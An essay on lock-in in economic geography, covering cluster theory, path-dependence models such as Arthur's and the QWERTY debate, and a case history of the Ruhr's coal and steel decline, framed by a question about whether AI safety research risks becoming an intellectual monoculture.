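# Regional and Cognitive Lock-in: How Successful Clusters Become Rigid, and Whether AI Safety Research Is at Risk

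## What it means for a region to be locked in

In economic geography, a region is locked in when it would benefit from changing course but stays on the same one because its past makes change hard. Geographers apply the term mostly to old industrial regions, such as the Ruhr in Germany, with its coal and steel, and Detroit, with its cars. These regions industrialised early, specialised in a few heavy or mass industries and later declined with them. Geographers usually explain that the business ties, shared beliefs and political alliances that had helped these regions succeed later made them slow to change. Research fields also gather in particular places, and they may run a similar risk.

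### What closeness gives, and what it may cost

A cluster is a group of firms or research organisations that do related work, are located close together, and are connected by trade, hiring and personal acquaintance. Porter (2000), in *Location, Competition, and Economic Development*, gives the example of California wine, where the cluster includes 680 commercial wineries, several thousand independent growers, nearby makers of barrels, labels and irrigation equipment, and a university winemaking programme at Davis.

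The economist Alfred Marshall gave the classic account of why such places thrive in *Principles of Economics* (1890). Suppliers who work for many neighbours can keep costly, highly specialised machines in constant use. Employers can find workers with the right skills, and workers who lose one job can find another nearby. Marshall wrote that the secrets of the trade are "as it were in the air", so children learn them unconsciously and people build on each other's improvements. Porter adds the pressure of rivalry, since managers have few excuses for doing worse than a nearby competitor who pays the same wages and electricity price.

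All these gains depend on the work staying roughly the same. If the product changes, specialised machines lose their use and local workers have the wrong skills. The ideas that circulate locally are mostly about improving what everybody already makes. Porter, who generally favours clusters, concedes that where firms share one approach to competing, "a sort of groupthink" can suppress new ideas, and that firms may be slow to drop old partners who no longer help them. Grabher (2006), in *Trading routes, bypasses, and risky intersections*, recalls that geographers wrote warmly about close regional networks in the 1990s, and that warnings about "ties that bind" becoming "ties that blind" were rare at first.

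Pouder and St. John (1996), in *Hot Spots and Blind Spots*, explain how the change might happen. They compare firms in a fast-growing cluster with rivals in the same industry elsewhere. At first the clustered firms have cheaper access to suppliers, labour and investors, and they innovate more. Then their managers begin to treat neighbouring firms as the whole competition, because those firms are so easy to watch. The clustered firms imitate each other, costs rise as the place fills up, and a rival or technology from outside catches them unprepared. Pouder and St. John argue that firms outside the cluster suffer less from the same shock. They base their argument on existing theories of organisations and offer it as propositions for others to test, so it describes a possible mechanism but doesn't establish how often clusters decline this way.

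### Path dependence and three kinds of lock-in

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on its own earlier events, including small or accidental ones. The economic historian Douglas Puffert writes in *Path dependence* that people may make a choice because of passing conditions, and the choice can persist long after those conditions have gone. For example, a town may have steelworks today because there was once coal under it, even though the coal now arrives by ship.

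Path dependence can lead a region to a good outcome as well as a bad one. Paul David's *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* defines a path-dependent process mathematically, as a random process whose long-run distribution of outcomes depends on its own history, and shows that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. Lock-in in the sense used above is narrower than path dependence, since it requires that a better course was open. Some geographers also write of "positive lock-in" for the earlier period, when specialisation still promotes growth, but "lock-in" alone normally means the harmful phase.

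The geographer Gernot Grabher distinguished three sources of rigidity in a 1993 study of the Ruhr, and most later writers have kept the scheme.

- Functional lock-in is rigidity that comes from close and exclusive relations between firms, such as suppliers tied to a few large customers.
- Cognitive lock-in is rigidity that comes from a shared view of the world that leads people to misread signs of change, for instance to take a permanent fall in demand for an ordinary slump.
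- Political lock-in is rigidity that comes from an alliance of firms, unions and governments that protects the existing industry.

In practice, these kinds of lock-in mix. In *Lock-in, resilience and path development in old industrial regions*, Valdaliso, Suárez and colleagues (2025) stress how strongly the cognitive and political kinds support each other. People who believe that the old industry will recover have good reason to campaign for subsidies, and subsidies make the belief easier to hold. The labels vary a little. In *Structural and transformative change*, Koschatzky and Hansmeier (2026), citing Grabher, warn that one-sided specialisation can end in "institutional, functional, or political" lock-in.

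### Adaptation and adaptability

Grabher's account of the Ruhr rests on a distinction between adaptation, a region's fit with present conditions, and adaptability, its capacity to cope with conditions not yet known.

A hypothetical workshop in a steel town makes one valve for one steelworks. Over twenty years, its owner has bought machines that cut only that valve. The workshop employs no designer, because the steelworks sends the drawings, and no salesman, because it has only one customer. Its valves are cheap and almost never fail, and each of these decisions was sensible. Then the steelworks changes to a process that doesn't need the valve. Nobody at the workshop can design a different product or knows what other buyers want. A second workshop nearby, which makes small batches for five trades, has had higher costs for all twenty years, but it still has four customers besides the steelworks.

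The first workshop was better adapted than the second but less adaptable, because what made it so good at its job also took away its room to change. Grabher and Stark (1997), in *Organizing Diversity*, make the same argument about whole economies. After socialism ended in Eastern Europe, many economists advised governments there to copy Western institutions as fast as possible. Grabher and Stark reply that copying might improve adaptation in the short run, but losing other ways of organising firms would harm adaptability later. They illustrate this with the Naskapi, hunters in Labrador, who held a caribou's shoulder bone over the fire each evening and used the smoke marks to choose where to hunt the next day. Returning to wherever they had just found game would have worked for a while, but it would then have emptied that area of caribou.

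Pike, Dawley and Tomaney (2010), in *Resilience, adaptation and adaptability*, associate adaptation with tight links between firms, workers and governments and with movement along a path already chosen, and adaptability with looser links, which let one part of a region try something new without disrupting the rest. Sociologists call close, frequent relationships strong ties and those between acquaintances weak ties.

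Looser links would have made regions more adaptable, but adaptability has drawbacks. Pike and colleagues note that leaving a successful path brings uncertainty, inefficiency and political unpopularity, at least at first. Grabher and Stark add that a region can have too much variety, because weak ways of organising production may survive at the expense of better ones if the two are never compared. So a region that specialised, grew rich for eighty years and then struggled did not necessarily choose badly. Whether it was locked in depends on what its people did as the conditions that had rewarded specialisation disappeared.

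### Decline without lock-in

A coal region will shrink if foreign coal becomes much cheaper, even if its people are open-minded and understand what is happening. Marshall wrote in 1890 that a district that depends chiefly on one industry is liable to "extreme depression" if demand for its product falls or its raw material runs short. Lock-in is therefore one of several possible explanations for a decline in a region's output and jobs.

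A standard piece of arithmetic called shift-share analysis, which Valdaliso and colleagues apply to two regions of northern Spain, helps to pull the two apart. It splits the change in a region's employment into three sums over its industries *i*:

change in jobs = Σ Xᵢ·g + Σ Xᵢ·(gᵢ − g) + Σ Xᵢ·(gᵢᵣ − gᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the number of jobs the region has in industry *i* at the start, g is the national growth rate of all employment, gᵢ is the industry's national growth rate, and gᵢᵣ is its growth rate in the region. The first sum gives the jobs the region would have gained if its employment had grown at the national rate. The next gives the effect of having more or less than the national share of fast-growing industries. The last gives the jobs gained or lost because the region's industries grew faster or slower than the same industries nationwide.

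A hypothetical region has 60,000 jobs in coal and 40,000 in services. Over ten years, national employment grows by 5 percent, with coal jobs falling by 40 percent and service jobs rising by 10 percent. In the region, coal jobs fall by 50 percent and service jobs rise by only 5 percent.

| | Coal | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| National growth | +3,000 | +2,000 | +5,000 |
| Industry mix | −27,000 | +2,000 | −25,000 |
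| Regional performance | −6,000 | −2,000 | −8,000 |
| Actual change | −30,000 | +2,000 | −28,000 |

Most of the jobs were lost because the region depended on coal when coal collapsed. Only 8,000 were lost because its industries did worse than the same industries elsewhere, and even those losses may have had ordinary causes, such as thin seams, rather than lock-in. The calculation can't be used to rule out lock-in either. If the region's leaders had spent the previous thirty years keeping other employers out, the resulting job losses would appear in the industry-mix row and look like bad luck. Researchers can use shift-share to decide where to look, but they still have to find out what people knew and did.

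### Four questions for any claim of lock-in

Writers on regions have not always defined lock-in so strictly. Martin and Sunley (2006), in *Path dependence and regional economic evolution*, complained that the term had no clear meaning and that little was known about why some regions become locked in while others reinvent themselves. Martin, in *Rethinking Regional Path Dependence*, later argued that the standard model suits continuity much better than change. A region can also have the conditions that favour lock-in without becoming locked in. The geographer Robert Hassink listed such conditions, including one industry with at least 30 percent of manufacturing jobs, large capital-intensive firms and influential unions. Valdaliso and colleagues find that the Spanish regions of Asturias and the Basque Country both had economic structures conducive to lock-in in the late 1970s, but the Basque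 Country still changed course.

A claim that a particular region was locked in has to answer four questions.

1. *Was there a sign that conditions had changed?* People in the region must have been able to see it at the time: falling orders, a rival's lower price, a new process already working somewhere else. Historians know how the story ended, and that makes many ambiguous signs look plain.

2. *Did local people miss the sign or resist it?* They might have taken it for a passing slump, or understood it well and fought to keep things as they were. If they saw the change, tried hard to respond and failed, they had a weak position or bad luck.

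3. *Did ties, beliefs or politics cause this?* There are other reasons to stay in an old trade. A blast furnace that its owners have already paid for can earn money for years after anybody would build a new one. Banks may refuse to lend, or a head office in another country may take the decisions. The evidence has to connect the delay to something specific, such as a supplier with no other customers, a management report that waves a competitor away or a subsidy that firms and unions won together.

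4. *Did comparable people elsewhere do better?* If everyone in an industry made the same mistake, wherever they worked, the region did not cause it. The comparison can be with firms outside the cluster, as in Pouder and St. John's theory, or with a similar region.

The Basque Country and Asturias were similar enough to make a useful comparison, but they differed too much for leadership to be the only reason they diverged. Between 2007 and 2019, the regional-performance part of the shift-share calculation, measured against the change in employment in Spain as a whole, was +9.2 percent for the Basque Country and −7.5 percent for Asturias. Valdaliso and colleagues attribute the divergence since the 1980s largely to what local leaders did, and they may well be right. But in 1978 mining employed 28 percent of industrial workers in Asturias and less than 1 percent in the Basque Country, and the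 Basque Country also had much wider powers over its own taxes.

### The question for AI safety, and where evidence comes from

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or the pursuit of unintended aims. Much of it takes place in the San Francisco Bay Area. The question is whether working near one another, which helps researchers, could also turn the field into an intellectual monoculture, in which most people share premises, research agendas and standards of evidence, so that errors in these go unchallenged. The four questions apply to a research field as they do to a coal region, with theories and methods in place of products.

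No single kind of evidence answers all four questions. Economists have built formal models that show how a process can settle on an inferior outcome even when everyone in it acts sensibly, though the models cannot establish whether this happened in any real region. Case histories of the Ruhr and Detroit provide the most direct evidence of what people saw and how they reacted, but one region's history cannot show what would have happened otherwise. Researchers therefore also compare clusters that faced the same change and had different outcomes. Others study successful firms that could not change, looking for the same rigidity inside a single organisation, where records are better and regional politics matter less. Sociologists have measured who deals with whom and what news they pass on. In simulations and laboratory experiments, researchers can vary these links and observe how well a group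 searches for solutions, although the tasks are much simpler than running a steelworks. Regional statistics cover hundreds of places and can show how often new industries grow out of old skills, but they seldom record what people believed.

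## Formal models of path dependence

Economists built small mathematical models of path dependence, first for rival technologies and then for places. The models explain well why an economy might stay as it is, but they provide weaker grounds for thinking that staying that way is harmful, and they explain almost nothing about how a region changes.

### Arthur's two technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), modeled two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must choose immediately and never switches. There are two types of adopter, R-types, who naturally prefer A, and S-types, who naturally prefer B, and each arrival is equally likely to be either. Both technologies improve with use, so the payoff from choosing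 one rises with the number of people who have already chosen it.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-type | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r and s are the amounts that each of them adds to the payoff. The natural preferences mean that aR is larger than bR, and bS larger than aS. An S-type will still give up B and take A if aS + s·nA is larger than bS + s·nB, which happens when

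nA − nB > (bS − aS)/s

R-types give up A in the same way when B's lead is larger than (aR − bR)/r.

Suppose adopters get 10 from the technology they prefer and 5 from the other, plus 2 for each person who has already adopted the one they choose. The threshold is then a lead of 5/2, so once one technology is three adopters ahead, everyone who arrives later chooses it. The table shows one possible order of arrival.

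| Arrival | Type | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | S | 7 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | R | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 4 | R | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
| 5 | R | 16 | 7 | A | 3 |
| 6 | S | 13 | 12 | A | 4 |
| 7 | S | 15 | 12 | A | 5 |

Arrivals three to five all happened to be R-types. The sixth arrival, an S-type, likes B better but gets more from A, as will every later S-type. If arrivals three to five had been S-types, everyone would have ended up with B.

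Until one side reaches its threshold, A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, like the winnings of a gambler betting on a fair coin. The online note *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* uses this to show that one technology is certain to take over eventually. If each side needs a lead of three, this takes nine arrivals on average, and both technologies are equally likely to win. If A needs a lead of three and B needs a lead of six, A wins with probability 6/(3 + 6), or two thirds. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could calculate these probabilities but couldn't predict which technology would win.

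An earlier version, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), adds that a small subsidy can't undo the result. In the example, a payment of just over 1 would bring S-types back to B when A leads by three, but it would take more than 95 when A leads by fifty. If returns are constant or diminishing, the market instead tends towards an even split, whatever the order of arrival.

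But the lock-in in the table hurts nobody who arrives later. If all the later S-types agreed to switch to B once A led by three, each would get 1 less than by staying with A, and that gap would never close because both technologies gain at the same rate. Lock-in harms later adopters only if the neglected technology would have improved faster. Arthur's 1989 article also gives an example of this, in which all adopters are alike. The first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B, but B gains faster and is the better choice once more than thirty people use it. The first adopter chooses A, which gives the second even more reason to choose it, and so nobody ever adopts B.

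### Choosing a place

Arthur's *Silicon Valley Locational Clusters* (1989) models competition between regions instead of technologies. Firms enter an industry in random order, differ in which region suits them, and gain from having other firms nearby. If that gain grows without limit, one region will certainly end up with the whole industry. If the gain has a ceiling, some orders of entry still concentrate the industry in one region, but others leave the regions sharing it as they would if firms gained nothing from each other. A ceiling seems more realistic, since rents and wages rise as a cluster fills up.

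Arthur also used a simpler device, the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one white ball. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Each ball represents a firm, and its colour represents the firm's region. Each draw represents an employee who leaves a firm to start a new one nearby, so a region with a share x of the existing firms gets the next one with probability x.

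The regions' shares of the industry soon settle down. If each region starts with one firm, the third firm moves a region's share from 50 percent to 67 or 33 percent, while the thousandth can move it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Every long-run split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one of the two identical regions will end up with more than 90 percent of the industry.

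Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (1987), studied urn models in which a region's probability of attracting the next firm can be any function f(x) of its current share x. The region's share tends to rise where f(x) is above x and fall where it is below. For example, if a region with 60 percent of the firms attracts 70 percent of new ones, and a region with 40 percent attracts 30 percent, both move away from an even split. The shares can often settle at any of several values, and the first few draws have the most influence on which one.

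These are models of where an industry locates, and only newcomers make choices in them. They help to explain why steel firms gathered in one valley and not the next, but not why the people there stayed with steel once it no longer paid. Even a very old effect may not be permanent, because the region may still be recovering slowly. In *Persistence and Path Dependence* (2021), Allen and Donaldson ask separately how long the effects of a temporary local shock last and when such a shock changes a place for good.

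### QWERTY and the three degrees

The typewriter keyboard is the standard example of a bad outcome that nobody can leave. In his 1983 paper, Arthur describes how Christopher Sholes, whose early machines jammed, arranged the letters in 1873 so that the typing bars of most words came up from different directions. The top row began with QWERTY. Remington produced about a thousand of the machines, employers bought them, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it. The layout stayed in use after the jamming problem disappeared.

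Paul David made the case famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In David's account, August Dvorak's keyboard of the 1930s was much faster than QWERTY, but typists didn't learn it because few offices had the machines, and offices didn't buy the machines because few typists had learned it. He repeated a claim that a typist who retrained would recover the cost within ten days. According to Arthur's *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy* (1994), David had earlier raised the usual objection in conversation, that if there were a better keyboard, people would be using it.

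The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made that objection in earnest. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they argued that the trials favouring Dvorak's keyboard were badly controlled, and that a US government trial in 1956 had found no case for retraining typists. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they separated three claims that they thought other writers had conflated. A steel town can illustrate all three.

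- *First-degree path dependence.* The town took up steel rather than shipbuilding for some trivial reason, and changing now would be expensive. But steel was as good a choice as any, so the town has lost nothing.
- *Second-degree path dependence.* Shipbuilding turned out to be better, but nobody could have known this when the town chose. People may regret the choice, though it wasn't a mistake given what they knew.
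- *Third-degree path dependence.* A better course is or was available, people know or could know that its benefits exceed the full cost of changing, and they still don't take it.

A claim of regional lock-in requires third-degree path dependence, because it says the region could have changed course and benefited. The claim is about what the region did later, so the founding choice may still have been a first- or second-degree case. Arthur wrote in 1983 that none of the formal models fits the most common real case, in which a technology suits the conditions of its time, the conditions change, and by then users and their other machinery have adjusted to it. An old industrial region seems much closer to this case than to a race between two new technologies.

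Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that third-degree cases are common, because anyone who knows of a better course can make money by getting others to take it. They reinterpret Arthur's example, in which B starts badly but improves quickly, as a contest between two industrial sites. A landowner at B can charge the first firms low rents, or even pay them to come, and recover the loss from later firms that will pay high rents to be near them. The landowner at A can do the same, but if enough firms will eventually come, B will create more total wealth and its owner can afford to offer more.

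Liebowitz and Margolis take their historical evidence from the contest between two home video formats, Betamax and VHS. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for two years. JVC's VHS, which used a larger cassette and recorded for longer, went on sale in the United States in the summer of 1977. It was outselling Beta within months, and by mid-1979 it led by more than two to one. Arthur had used video recorders as an example of how luck and early gains tilt a market, and had remarked that the market chose badly if Beta was technically superior. Liebowitz and Margolis cite technical reviews that found no general advantage in Beta's picture, and they conclude that buyers chose VHS because they wanted to record whole films.

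The VHS case shows that a two-year lead can vanish when a rival offers something people want, but it is a weak guide to regions. Most people who bought VHS in 1977 had never owned a video recorder, so they had nothing to give up, whereas a steelworker has a house, a pension and twenty years of skill in one place. The landowner argument also requires an owner who gains from the change. A steel company that owns most of the land in a town would not welcome a new employer that bids for its workers.

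Liebowitz and Margolis define a better arrangement as infeasible if it fails only because organising it would cost too much. This is a reasonable warning against comparing real economies with imaginary ones, but applied strictly, it could exclude almost any case of lock-in, because whatever kept people from changing can be counted as a cost. For a region, it helps to ask what the cost consisted of. Clearing a polluted site is an ordinary cost, but a firm's resistance to competitors for its workers is one of the things that writers on political lock-in are trying to explain.

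### A region is not a keyboard

In 2006 the geographers Martin and Sunley raised a different objection, that the models of David and Arthur explain persistence but not change. In Arthur's model, once A's lead passes the threshold, no event inside the model can bring B back. Anyone who applies it to a region must therefore add an outside shock, such as a war or a new foreign rival, each time the region does something new. In 2010 Martin called for a theory in which regions can also change from within.

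Martin and Sunley also objected to treating a region as a single technology. Everyone in an office can settle on QWERTY, but a region has many industries, along with banks, colleges and councils, and each has its own history. Steel may stagnate while food processing grows. Whether the whole region is stuck depends on how these histories connect, which Martin and Sunley call path interdependence. If the machine shops, the railway and the technical college all serve the steelworks, a decline in steel hurts them too. Grabher's functional lock-in describes a connection of this kind, which Arthur's model does not include.

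For an account of change, Martin borrowed three ideas from political scientists who study how institutions alter gradually.

Layering is the addition of new elements to a structure that stays in place. In an industry, the new elements may be firms or products, and each changes the whole a little. Silicon Valley had chip makers in the 1960s. Makers of personal computers, and then internet companies, grew up beside them. The chip makers didn't have to fail first, but after forty years the work done in the valley was mostly different.

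In conversion, people turn an existing structure to a new use. In the late 1860s, one of the sewing machine workshops in Coventry, in the English Midlands, began to build velocipedes, an early kind of bicycle. The city became a centre of the bicycle trade, and some of its bicycle firms, including Rover, later made cars. Workers who could cut and fit small metal parts accurately were useful in all three trades.

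Recombination joins existing resources that have been used separately. When Danish firms began to make wind turbines in the 1970s, they drew on two groups, neither of which could easily have made a good turbine alone. Farm machinery manufacturers knew how to build sturdy outdoor equipment, and boatbuilders knew how to shape fibreglass, the material for the blades.

Layering, conversion and recombination all build change out of what already exists, so path dependence no longer has to mean a lack of change. But Martin's account is less precise than Arthur's model, which gives a threshold and a probability and has assumptions that one can check against a case. Martin's three terms describe changes that have already happened and can't be used to predict which steel town will manage them. Later research on relatedness, the degree to which industries share skills, tries to predict some of this.

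Martin's proposal drew several replies in 2012. Dragos Simandan also looked for alternatives to the standard model. Jan Drahokoupil proposed "punctuated co-evolution" rather than choose between lock-in and steady evolution. In his model, industries and institutions change together, and short periods of rapid change interrupt longer calm ones. Stijn Oosterlynck called for a political-economy approach, which looks at who gains from the present path and what power they have to keep it. Oosterlynck's point seems to me the most damaging of the three, because Martin's mechanisms, like Arthur's equations, leave out these interests and their power. One can fully describe a conversion from bicycles to cars without mentioning anyone who tried to stop it.

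### Power, beliefs and the freedom to leave

Each adopter in Arthur's model makes one choice, and none can block another's. In a real region, a large employer can refuse to sell land, and a government can pay an old industry to continue. Liebowitz and Margolis touch on this in a footnote, citing the economist Oliver Williamson for the idea that people may deliberately make a political bargain hard to change so that the parties will keep to it. A subsidy that firms and unions won together may be hard to change for that reason.

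Arthur also assumed that adopters choose with perfect knowledge of the returns they will get from each technology, so cognitive lock-in can't arise in his model. Other models let people learn from experience or from each other. These include simulations of learning in networks and accounts of the competency trap, in which practice makes an inferior method work better for people than a superior one they haven't yet learned.

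Arthur came close to describing cognitive lock-in when writing about economists. In the preface to the 1994 book, Arthur recalls that the paper on competing technologies spent six years going from journal to journal, and attributes this to the profession's assumptions rather than to hostile editors. Economists had adopted these assumptions because they made the mathematics easier, then kept accepting them mainly because other economists did, so work with different assumptions didn't look like economics. This is increasing returns to a belief, in a research field rather than a coal region. But it is the account of an author whose paper journals had rejected, and Arthur also reports in the preface that the subject was fashionable by 1993.

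Finally, nobody in the model can leave. Adopters keep their first choice forever, and newcomers must take A or B even if they would have preferred something else. People in a declining region can move away, and many do. This limits the harm to them, but it may make the region more rigid. When a young engineer who sees no future in steel takes a job in another city, the town loses one of the people most likely to start something new.

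## The Ruhr: a case history of three kinds of lock-in

The Ruhr is a district of about five million people in the western German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. In 1951 the state produced 90 percent of West Germany's coal and 80 percent of its iron and steel, according to Goch's *Betterment without Airs*. Both industries later lost most of their customers, and the region was slow to find other work. Grabher proposed the three kinds of lock-in to explain why a place with so much capital, skill and organisation had such trouble changing.

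### From the first short shifts to the last mine

Large-scale coal mining in the Ruhr began around 1840. Cheap coal attracted steelworks, then power stations and chemical plants, and Germans call these industries together the *Montankomplex*, the coal and steel complex. *Analysis of the historical structural change in the German hard coal mining* (Dahlbeck, Gärtner et al., 2022), a case study for the German Environment Agency, reports that the region's population grew tenfold in about seventy years, to 3.8 million in the 1920s. *Socio-economic Analysis of North Rhine-Westphalia* (Bross and Walter, 2000) dates the first signs of trouble to the years between the world wars. Bross and Walter argue that postwar rebuilding and the Korean War temporarily raised demand for coal and steel, which postponed the crisis and left firms with too much capacity.

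The coal crisis began in 1957–58. About 500,000 people worked in the Ruhr's mines at the time, roughly one inhabitant in ten. Germany had removed its import duties on oil, and cheap coal was arriving from the United States. On 22 February 1958 Ruhr miners worked the first shortened shifts, and pits soon began to close. The table gives Dahlbeck and colleagues' figures for all German hard coal. In 1957 the Ruhr produced 123 million of the 150 million tons mined in Germany.

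| Year | Coal mined (million tons) | Mines | Employees | Sold for heating | Sold to steelmakers | Sold to power stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | about 150 | 173 | 607,300 | 68.1 | 30.3 | 18.0 |
| 1970 | 113.7 | 69 | 252,700 | 28.5 | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| 1980 | 87.9 | 39 | 186,800 | 9.4 | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| 1990 | 71.0 | 27 | 130,300 | 4.1 | 19.8 | 39.3 |
| 2000 | 34.3 | 12 | 58,100 | 0.7 | 10.0 | 27.6 |
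| 2015 | 6.4 | 3 | 9,600 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

Between 1957 and 1970 coal output fell by a quarter but mining employment fell by 58 percent, because coal mined per employee rose from 247 to 450 tons a year. At the 1970 rate, 333,000 people could have mined as much coal as in 1957, so roughly three quarters of the job losses would have happened even if sales had not fallen. This estimate is rough because closing the least productive pits must have raised average output per employee. Other sectors hired many of the miners who left, and in 1970 unemployment in the Ruhr was only 0.6 percent, compared with 0.5 percent in West Germany as a whole.

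The steel crisis of 1974 did more damage because West Germany's long post-war boom was ending at the same time. Jobs in the state's iron industry, most of them in the Ruhr, fell from 219,000 in 1958 to 154,000 in 1987 and 85,000 in 1994. Hoesch, one of the big steel groups, nearly went bankrupt in 1981, and its workforce shrank from 24,000 in 1957 to 13,000 in 1987. By 1990 unemployment in the Ruhr had reached 10.8 percent, against 6.6 percent in West Germany. The Ruhr's last coal mine closed in December 2018, after decades of government subsidies.

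Steel has outlasted coal but is still shrinking. In November 2024 Thyssenkrupp, which runs the largest remaining steelworks in Duisburg, announced it would cut its steel workforce from about 27,000 to 16,000 by 2030, partly by selling or contracting out some of the work. The company blamed overcapacity and cheap imports, especially from Asia. In 2025 it agreed terms with the metalworkers' union IG Metall that rule out compulsory redundancies. On that timetable, the Ruhr in 2026 is in the early years of another long, negotiated contraction.

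### What Grabher studied

Grabher's account came out of a research project on relations between firms. The geographer's university page, HCU Hamburg's *Gernot Grabher*, dates the project from December 1987 to December 1990 and describes its subject as new forms of collaboration in the Ruhr's coal, iron and steel industry. The Fritz Thyssen Foundation, a Swedish research council and a Fraunhofer institute funded it. Grabher presented a first version at a Berlin workshop in June 1990 and published the chapter in 1993 as *The Weakness of Strong Ties*, a title that reverses a famous argument about the strength of weak ties.

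The project's timing affects how reliable each part of the account is. The steel groups were reorganising while the project ran, so Grabher could study their dealings with suppliers as they happened. But the first short shifts had come thirty years earlier, so the project had to rely on records, earlier studies and memory for what managers and politicians had believed in 1958.

### Functional lock-in: suppliers with nobody else to sell to

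*What Distinguishes 'Good' from 'Bad' Industrial Agglomerations?* (Hassink, 1997) summarises Grabher's 1990 argument, which begins with the firms that made equipment for the mines and steelworks. The large companies designed what they needed and sent blueprints to these suppliers, which built to them. The suppliers sold through personal acquaintance, so they could do without marketing departments, and they needed little research of their own. Both savings made sense as long as orders kept coming. When the large companies cut back, the suppliers, like the valve workshop imagined earlier, had nothing to offer other buyers.

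Bross and Walter similarly describe the Ruhr's small and medium-sized firms as extremely specialised, with many depending entirely on customers in coal and steel. Most did no research, because the large companies did it in-house and passed on little of what they learned. The smaller firms also had few partners outside the industry, at home or abroad, who might have told them about other markets.

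The Ruhr's suppliers had depended on large customers from the beginning. Hassink, drawing on the political scientist Gary Herrigel, points out that the Ruhr had few craft workshops before industrialisation, unlike Baden-Württemberg in the south. The founders of the big companies therefore had to organise their own supplies, and only later handed some of this work to outside firms.

Government policy then tied the coal and steel industries more closely together. To steady the coal industry, the federal government paid steelmakers from the 1960s to use German coal. So when foreign competitors took orders from the steelworks in the 1970s, the mines lost sales too.

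The best evidence that these ties did harm comes from Goch, a historian who takes a favourable view of how the Ruhr managed its decline. Goch notes that some of the industries in which the Ruhr fell behind were growing or holding steady elsewhere in West Germany, and attributes their weakness in the Ruhr to their ties with the old industries. In the shift-share calculation described earlier, these losses count as regional performance rather than industry mix. One would expect such losses if a machine maker in Essen sold to mines while a similar firm in Stuttgart sold to car factories.

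### Cognitive lock-in: a slump that did not end

Coal and steel had always had good and bad years, so managers in the Ruhr had learned to keep skilled workers through a slump and wait for orders to recover. Almost everyone they dealt with had learned the same thing. Grabher argued that this shared outlook led people to treat a lasting fall in demand as another slump. Information from outside might have corrected them, but functional lock-in had left suppliers with few outside contacts, which made cognitive lock-in more likely.

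The Korean War also encouraged the mistake by reviving demand in the early 1950s. After oil prices jumped in 1973, German coal briefly looked profitable again, and planners discussed using nuclear heat to turn it into other fuels. Dahlbeck and colleagues find that the oil crisis strengthened the "Ruhr area myth", the belief that the region's future still lay in coal and steel. They write that until the mid-1980s, policymakers hoped either to modernise the old industries or to find one big replacement for them.

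This is the least secure part of the explanation. In 1974 there were good reasons to expect oil to stay expensive, and many people far from the Ruhr expected the same. Not all of the region's politicians shared the optimism. In the first years of the coal crisis, the Christian Democrats and Free Democrats who governed North Rhine-Westphalia understood what was happening and said that closures couldn't be prevented and that the mining industry must help itself.

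Public statements are also poor evidence of what people believed. A mining director asking for a subsidy will say that coal has a future whether or not he believes it. Dahlbeck and colleagues reconstructed the debate mostly from other historians' work and from interviews with five experts in 2017. These sources show what politicians and firms argued for, but they reveal much less about whether the steel and coal managers of 1960 were mistaken or merely bargaining.

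### Political lock-in: the coalition for coal and steel

Each member of the coalition that defended the old industries had its own reason to join. Large companies wanted subsidies and a secure supply of skilled workers. Unions wanted to protect their members, and a 1951 law gave them unusual power to do it. The law required mining and steel companies to have a labour director on the executive board, whom the supervisory board could not appoint against the votes of the workers' representatives. Town councils received much of their tax income from coal and steel. The Social Democrats were at first passive about the mines, but took up their cause in 1963 and 1964 under pressure from the towns. They led the state government from 1966 to 2005.

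The members preferred to settle disagreements privately before a vote. Grabher called this a "preperestroika consensus culture", comparing it to the Soviet Union before Gorbachev's reforms. In the state parliament, members of all parties formed a "coal parliamentary group" in 1964 to press for the industry's interests, and it lasted until 2005.

The coalition won a series of federal laws. From 1965, power stations received tax benefits for burning German coal rather than oil. A 1974 law fixed how much coal electricity companies had to buy, and consumers paid for it until 1995 through a levy on their bills, the *Kohlepfennig* or coal penny. The table of coal sales shows the effect in 1990, when steelmakers and power stations bought five sixths of German coal under arrangements that politicians had made. By then, a mine's prospects depended more on political talks in Bonn than on finding customers.

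Hassink, summarising this literature, says such support takes away entrepreneurs' incentive to try something new. Subsidies also gave firms a reason to put off change, because a company with a guaranteed buyer for its coal could earn more by defending that guarantee than by starting a business it had no experience in.

### The land lockout

The most concrete charge against the coal and steel companies is that they kept other employers out by refusing to sell them land, a practice historians call the *Bodensperre*, or land lockout. Gärtner, in *An attempt at preventive action in the transformation of coal-mining regions*, writes that mining companies owned much of the land that fell vacant as pits closed, and for a long time refused to make it available to investors. Dahlbeck and colleagues find that local companies were still doing this in the 1970s, which left the state and the towns without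 suitable sites to offer a large newcomer. Hassink attributes the refusals to large companies' fear of losing qualified employees to competitors. With unemployment below one percent in 1970, those employees would have been hard to replace.

The state's next steps support the charge. When the federal government pushed the mining companies to merge their pits into a single firm, Ruhrkohle AG, in 1969, the old companies kept their land and housing. Ten years later the state set up the Ruhr Property Fund to bring former mining sites back into use. Pollution was part of the reason, since some sites needed cleaning before anyone could build on them, so not every colliery stood empty because its owner was guarding the local labour supply. The accounts also overlap, as Gärtner co-wrote the Environment Agency study. But they agree with Bross and Walter, who mention land reserved for the traditional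 industries as one obstacle to change.

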